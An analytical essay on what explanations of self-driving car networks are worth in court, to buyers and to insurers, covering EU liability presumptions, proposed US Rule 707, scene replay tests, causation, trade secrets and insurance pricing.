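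The causal link could be impossible to prove if nobody can fully explain the network, so the Directive helps claimants. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

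Article 10 also requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but, despite any disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and states that claimants need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is too difficult.

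A pedestrian hit by a car at a junction could therefore win without any explanation of the car's network. She might show that the car had slowed for people beside parked vans but had not slowed for her. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and may need a faithful explanation more than she does. Courts will have to decide how much evidence makes a defect "likely", and whether they can order a manufacturer to run new tests as well as hand over existing records.

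The Directive would also have treated a case like McGee's differently. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer can try to recover a share from that person afterwards.

### The proposed American evidence rule

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party calling an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered that evidence coming from a witness. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

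The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. It is not in force and cannot take effect before December 2027, even if it passes every remaining stage.

The proposed Rule 707 would fill a gap. The rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, applies to statements by people, so it often wouldn't exclude a sentence generated by a car. A lawyer could then show the jury "slowing for the pedestrian" without calling anyone to defend it. But Rule 707 would add nothing when an expert presents a heat map, because Rule 702 already applies. The opposing lawyer should ask that expert whether the map changes when someone randomises the network's weights.

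### Why a stated reason is not testimony

A car's stated reason for an action is part of its output, like its path, and the two may be only weakly related. In one simulator test, a single repeated word slowed a driving model more than its own stated reasons did. A driver who testifies "I braked because I saw her" may also be lying or mistaken, but the driver is reporting a memory under oath and a lawyer can question that account.

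Questioning the model after a crash does not help much. If an investigator asks why it did not brake, it calculates a new answer. The model has no memory of the drive apart from the data the investigator gives it, and rewording the question may change the answer. Its answer is therefore weaker evidence than a sentence the car logged before the impact.

The logged sentence can still be useful. If it mentions a pedestrian, the manufacturer will find it harder to argue that the car never detected her. An investigator can test whether the sentence depended on her by erasing her from the images and checking whether the sentence changes. Even if it does, the car's path may not have depended on the sentence.

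### Saving the scene and running it again

To test a stated reason, someone has to save more than the sentence. A usable record includes:

- the exact software version, with the network's weights
- the raw sensor data from before, during and after the crash
- the map and the sensor calibration
- anything the network carried over from earlier moments
- any random numbers it used to choose its path

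The mislabelled lane edge in the Cruise case shows why the map belongs on the list. Omeiza and Kunze quote a similar recommendation to the UK Law Commission that investigators should be able to interrogate automated systems after an incident and that key data should be stored.

A lawyer should ask for all this immediately, before an update replaces the software. If electronic data are lost, the US federal rules of civil procedure let a court tell jurors to assume the data were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. Intent is hard to prove, and few claimants will have someone who can recover the files.

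The investigator first runs the scene unchanged. If the software does not reproduce the original path, something is missing and she can learn little from further tests. If the random numbers are lost, she can run the scene 100 times. If the car fails to brake in only four of those runs, for example, the crash may have been an unlikely result of a system that usually brakes, which is still a serious fault in a large fleet.

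The investigator then changes one factor at a time. Suppose a car logged the sentence "keep speed, pedestrian waiting", stayed at 50 km/h and hit the pedestrian, who had stepped off the kerb 12 metres ahead. She replaces the sentence with "slow down, pedestrian may step out", and the planned speed stays at 50 km/h. She then restores the original sentence and adds a parked van to the images, and the planned speed falls to 30 km/h. The sentence did not determine the speed, and the network seems to have relied on vans when it should have responded to people.

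She still has to connect that fault to the injury. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 21 metres from 50 km/h. It would have stopped in time at 30 km/h, but at 50 km/h it would have hit her at about 40 km/h. A court needs both the replay, which supports the claim that the fault affected the speed, and this calculation, which supports the claim that the speed caused the injury.

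Uber's replay of the Tempe crash shows how little such a test can prove. When the NTSB asked for information about its changes, Uber ran the original sensor data through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is encouraging, but Uber had changed many things at once, so the result does not show which change mattered. And once the simulated car brakes, the recorded sensor data no longer match its position, so the rest of the result depends on a simulation.

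American lawyers generally can't use later safety improvements to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they may use them for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. They also can't use the NTSB's final accident report in a lawsuit for damages, though its investigators' factual reports may be admissible. A lawyer who wants to rely on a replay should therefore have an expert run the original software with one change.

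### When "but for" gives the wrong answer

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is known as the "but for" test. Quinn Emanuel applied it to the Cruise crash and wrote that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete, since robotaxis have to cope with other people's bad driving.

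The "but for" test can identify several causes at once. According to Exponent, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was if either the impact classification or the map had been correct. Exponent calls the classification error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but both are causes under the test. If different companies had supplied the map and the collision software, each would probably have preferred to have its own error called a contributing factor.

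The test fails when either of two causes is enough alone, as in the earlier example of a car that brakes for either a red light or a stopped car. Something close to this happened in Tempe, where either the one-second wait or the rule against braking hard when that could not prevent the crash was enough to block hard braking. Removing only the wait would have left the second rule in place, though the operator would have heard the alert a second earlier. Removing only the second rule would have left 0.2 seconds to brake. Tested separately, each rule seems to have made little difference to the speed of the impact.

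A rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph instead of 39 if neither rule had applied and braking had built up as fast as Uber later allowed. Both rules were Uber's, so it could hardly have shifted the blame from one to the other. If the rules had come from two separate suppliers, each supplier could have tried to blame the other.

A Minnesota court addressed this problem in 1920, in a case where a railway's fire may have merged with another fire before destroying a man's property. It held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. Under the American Law Institute's more recent summary of the law, two events each count as a cause of harm if either alone would have been enough to produce it. An investigator therefore has to test the effect of removing suspected causes together as well as separately.

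### Who should run the tests

The manufacturer is best placed to run a replay and has the most to lose from it. It can also fairly object to tests the claimant designs. If a planner behaves strangely in 2% of edited scenes, a claimant who tries 1,000 edits can show the jury 20 alarming ones and leave out the rest. The two sides could agree on the edits in advance, have a neutral expert run them on the manufacturer's premises, and disclose every result. This would protect the network's design and stop the manufacturer from choosing only favourable scenes.

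An injured person mostly needs compensation and may not care why the network failed. She also can't easily pay for months of expert work. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million, and that many similar cases had been dismissed or settled before trial. When a case settles, no court tests the explanation, and the public may never learn whether it was true. Europe's legal presumptions may help her more than any explanation method, if she can get the basic records.

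Insurers often pay the victim first and then try to recover the money. In Britain, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally has to compensate the victim and can then claim against whoever is responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer therefore has a reason to blame the software, just as the manufacturer has a reason to blame the driver. If the damage is minor, such as a dented door, a record of the speed, the pedals and whether a person or the software was driving will usually be enough. After a death or a serious injury, the insurer may be able and willing to pay for a replay that the victim could not afford.

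## What is an explanation worth to a company that buys, sells or insures self-driving systems?

An explanation of the network may help determine who pays millions after a fatal crash. But most companies have to judge what explanations are worth much earlier, when they are choosing a system to build, buy or insure and depend largely on what the seller tells them.

### Models that explain and cars on the road

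When NVIDIA (2026) launched the Alpamayo models in January, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they allow cars to "explain their driving decisions". In the same announcement, NVIDIA describes them as large "teacher models" that do not run in the car. Carmakers are meant to train smaller models to imitate them, a process called distillation, and install those instead. A distilled model is a different network and may rely on shortcuts that its teacher did not use, so the teacher's stated reasons may not apply to it.

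NVIDIA also claims that Alpamayo's reasoning traces "mirror human thought processes". Even if they do, that would make them plausible without showing that they reflect how the model chose its path. NVIDIA claims that a newer and larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has a planned path and stated reason that are "tightly coupled", and that developers can inspect its decisions. Its evidence is that the model ranks first among nearly 40 on LingoQA, a set of questions about road scenes. LingoQA compares a model's answers with those people gave, so a high score does not show that the reasons affected the path. The rivals NVIDIA names, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025. Outside tests of the link between the stated reason and the path were done on earlier Alpamayo models, and mostly found a modest effect.

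In 2023 Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end models, launched LINGO-1, which answered questions about driving scenes but did not drive. Wayve claimed in its *Robot car talk* that LINGO-1 would speed up development and build public trust. Its successor, LINGO-2, produces a path as well as a commentary, and Wayve tested it in simulation and on public roads, according to Automotive World. Wayve made the fairly modest claim that the results were a "strong initial signal".

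Wayve sells its AI Driver, which Uber plans to use to run robotaxis, starting in London (Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published the announcement). In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company needs a design for which it can build a "robust behavioral safety case", which is an argument about what the car does. A buyer would have to ask whether the AI Driver includes any version of LINGO.

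Motional's case is similar. It began driverless commercial rides on Uber's network in Las Vegas on 2 December (Roy and Sriram, 2026, *Hyundai-Backed Driverless Robotaxis Launch on Uber in Las Vegas*). Motional's concept layer, CW-Net, had run on an earlier experimental planner. Tomov predicts that such technology "could transition from research to a requirement", but does not claim that the commercial cars use it.

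Waymo argues that the system in its cars on the road avoids the "black box failures" of a pure end-to-end design by combining learned codes with readable objects. Waymo's crash record is good evidence that the cars are safe, but not that the readable objects are the reason.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, offers explicit safety rules. Its engineers published them in 2017 as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which they describe as white-box and interpretable. One rule sets the minimum gap to the car ahead:

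gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the leading car's speed, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower might accelerate at a during that time and then brake at b, while the leading car brakes as hard as B. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 23 metres. When this rule makes the car brake, an engineer can say exactly why, although the rule still depends on a neural network to measure the gap correctly.

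Tesla, as its European application shows, argues mainly from crash statistics.

### What explanations cost

If a person takes three minutes to write the reason for one training clip, labeling 100,000 clips takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. NVIDIA claims that Alpamayo 2 Super can write such labels itself and cut annotation "from months to days". A company could then check a random sample of 1,000 labels in 50 hours, at three minutes each. The check would show whether the reasons fit the scenes, but not whether a model trained on them will use those reasons to drive.

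Computing adds to the cost of an explanation. Alpamayo 2 Super has about 30 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 60 gigabytes of memory before the model processes any images. Developers are therefore expected to run it in the cloud, according to *NVIDIA releases open reasoning model for autonomous vehicles*. Smaller models can also be slow. The version of OneVL that wrote out its reasoning took 2.1 seconds longer than the version that did not, and a car at 50 km/h covers 29 metres in that time. A company can avoid the delay by having the model plan the path before it writes the text, but then the text cannot have influenced that path.

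Storing a self-driving system's written explanations costs almost nothing. A 100-character sentence ten times a second produces 3.6 megabytes of text an hour, while six cameras, at an assumed 5 megabits per second each, produce 13.5 gigabytes of video. A company that keeps the sentences and deletes the video saves a lot of money, but nobody can later test whether the sentences were true.

Explanations have to be produced again for every software update, which adds to their cost. The masking method that Yang, Liu and colleagues built for modern planners takes three to 21 minutes per frame, so 1,000 test frames would take one machine 50 to 350 hours per release. A carmaker can afford that much computing, but the engineers needed to work out what any differences between releases mean are probably scarcer.

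### Whether counterfactuals protect trade secrets

Zablocki and colleagues favour counterfactual explanations partly because a company can give them without disclosing its model or data. This is right for a single explanation, because a competitor who learns that a car would have kept going if the pedestrian had not been there learns nothing about the network's weights.

Many counterfactuals together reveal more about a model than one does. The smallest change that flips a decision puts the input on the boundary between the two decisions. If a model decides by a weighted sum of ten inputs, ten such points are generally enough to work out the boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs showed in 2020 that an attacker could use fairly few counterfactuals to copy models of this general kind, which work on tables of data. A driving network has hundreds of thousands of inputs and a far more complicated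 boundary, so limiting the number of counterfactuals should protect it well enough.

The training data are a little more exposed. Methods such as OCTET create their counterfactuals with an image generator, which can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training images. A company that trained the generator on its own recordings might reveal a recognisable street or face. It could use a public dataset instead.

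The bigger problem is that readers can't check a counterfactual that discloses nothing about the model. A buyer can get around this as a regulator can, by choosing the test scenes and having the seller run them. The seller hands over only the planned paths, which are enough to test an explanation but far too little to copy the network.

Companies and regulators keep much more than the model secret. Reuters found that regulators in six European countries, including Germany and Norway, would not release data on tests of Tesla's system, citing trade secrets. In the United States, Tesla asks the federal regulator to redact basic details of every crash involving its driver-assistance systems. An explanation method that keeps the network secret would not settle these disputes, because they are about test results and crash reports.

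### What companies get in return

The most believable commercial benefit is faster debugging. OCTET's counterfactuals helped people notice a planted flaw, and Tomov claims that CW-Net helped Motional's team understand and "ultimately resolve" the car's habit of stopping near a traffic cone. Neither result includes the time saved. If an explanation tool costs $2 million a year and an engineer's hour costs $150, the tool has to save about 13,000 hours a year to break even, which is the work of seven or eight people. To measure the time saved, a company could plant faults in copies of its planner, give the tool to half of its engineers and compare how long each group takes to fix them.

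NVIDIA also claims that Alpamayo's reasons support safety work "aligned with ISO/PAS 8800", the standard for AI in road vehicles. But when NVIDIA employees scored explanation methods against 19 criteria drawn partly from that standard, stated reasoning fully satisfied only three. The Dutch authority approved Tesla's system without requiring an explanation of the network's decisions. Explanations may still shorten a meeting in which an official asks why the car stopped, though this is a guess.

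In experiments, passengers often trusted a car more when it showed them what it had detected, but the experiments did not measure whether people booked more rides or paid more for them. Waymo already has plenty of customers, and it bases its public case for safety on its crash record.

### What insurers price on

Zablocki and colleagues group insurers with courts and regulators, but setting a price is a different job from settling liability. At its simplest, an insurer calculates

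expected cost per mile = claims per mile × average cost of a claim

and adds its expenses and profit. The formula has no term for the reason a car braked.

Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla owners 50% less for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving. Carrier Management reports that Tesla gives Lemonade access to car data showing whether the software or the person was driving. Lemonade also uses sensor readings and the software version (Crowdfund Insider, 2026), and promises lower prices as the software gets safer. It began offering the discount in Arizona in January and has since added other states, including Colorado. Tesla's own insurance gives drivers up to 10% off if they use the system for more than half of their miles. It is unclear what evidence Lemonade had for its much larger discount.

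An insurer can make money on such a discount without knowing what causes the difference. In the earlier invented example, the system appeared to prevent 48% of crashes only because owners used it on easy streets. An insurer that cut its price for those miles by 48% would still have charged the right amount. But it has some reason to care about causes, because the discount could persuade owners to use the system on hard streets too. If they used it equally on both, the crash rate would rise from 1.3 to 2.5 per million miles, and the insurer would be charging about half of what it needed.

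In the best-known actuarial study of robotaxis, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) counted nine property-damage claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have been expected to produce 78. The study compared claims and mileage without using explanations of the system's decisions. The difference is far too large to be chance, but nine claims are too few to set an exact price, since the true average over that distance could easily be between four and 17.

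Actuaries often handle small numbers with a credibility weight. By one common rule, an insurer relies fully on a group's own record after 1,082 claims, and with n claims gives it a weight of

Z = √(n / 1,082).

Nine claims get a weight of 9%, and the usual rate for human drivers gets the other 91%. This would turn an 88% reduction in claims into a discount of about 8%, which looks overcautious. At Waymo's rate, 1,082 claims would take about 3 billion miles, and the company would have replaced its software many times by then. Intervention tests might help by showing that a new version responds to the same things as the old one, which would give an insurer a better reason to count the old miles. None of these insurers is known to use the tests this way.

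American insurers have asked for simpler information, such as mileage and crash data. In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), NAMIC, a trade association whose members write 53% of US car insurance, supports a bill that would make companies report their driverless miles, injuries and unplanned stops. It asks for crash and incident data for "underwriting and rating", but not for explanations of models. By July, NAMIC was asking for data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

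Insurers are covering robotaxis anyway. Allianz Partners will provide fleet and product liability insurance for Waymo in London and Munich, and 38 American states have liability rules for autonomous vehicles, with minimum cover ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California (PYMNTS, *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, 2026). The Chinese developer WeRide has started an insurance programme with Allianz Insurance Singapore and Ping An (Leggett, *WeRide unveils insurance partnership for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

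Explanations matter more to the other half of the formula, the cost of a claim, but they are rarely worth the effort for routine claims. In *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, a sponsored article for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Allchorne (2026) advises British insurers to request only a core set of data if they can.

Very large verdicts could cancel out the savings from fewer crashes. An underwriter quoted in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) warns that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. Suppose that human drivers cause four claims per million miles, robotaxis cause one, and each claim costs $20,000. Claims then cost 8 cents a mile for human drivers and 2 cents for robotaxis. One $100 million verdict every billion miles would add 10 cents a mile to the robotaxi's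 cost, making the safer car more expensive to insure. A faithful explanation could help the defence in such a case, or show that it should settle. It could equally help the injured person, so its value to the insurer is in learning the truth before the trial.

### The legal risk of claiming too much

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had misled customers by calling its driver-assistance system "Autopilot". It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, which Tesla avoided by changing its marketing. Tesla's marketing also counted against it in the Benavides case, where punitive damages came to about $200 million.

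In its reports to the federal road safety agency after the San Francisco crash, Cruise did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. In 2024 it agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million for the omission, and it accepted a separate $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence the investigation. A true but incomplete explanation of a network's decision could similarly mislead an investigator.

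These cases concerned a product name and crash reports, not heat maps or stated reasons. But a seller who advertises that a display shows "why the car braked" makes a factual claim about the network. A more careful seller would advertise that the display shows what the cameras detected and would publish its error rate.

Statistics carry a similar risk. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), a news report rather than a legal ruling, found that Tesla used invalid comparisons to claim that its system is up to ten times safer than human drivers.

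NVIDIA lists Huang's claim about cars explaining their decisions among the "forward-looking statements" in its small print. American law gives companies some protection when investors sue over such forecasts, but not over statements about what a product already does, such as NVIDIA's description of Alpamayo 1's reasoning traces as "showing the logic behind each decision". A buyer who relies on such a claim should have the contract state it as a test result, with the software version and the failure rate.

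### Questions to ask the seller

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model that gives the explanations drive the car? | Yes, in this software version | No, the car has a smaller model trained to imitate it |
| What happens when you remove the stated cause? | Results from scenes we let you choose, including the failures | A set of demonstration videos |
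| How often are the explanations wrong? | Error rates for each situation, including pedestrians and cyclists | Passengers find them convincing |
| How much delay do they add? | A measurement on the car's own computer | A measurement in a data centre |
| What do you retest after an update? | The same scenes, before every release | Nothing, because the method has not changed |
| How often does the car crash? | Crashes and miles, by place and software version | A number of crashes without the miles |
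| What can we examine after a serious crash? | The sensor data and the exact software, with a neutral expert to rerun them | The reason the car logged |
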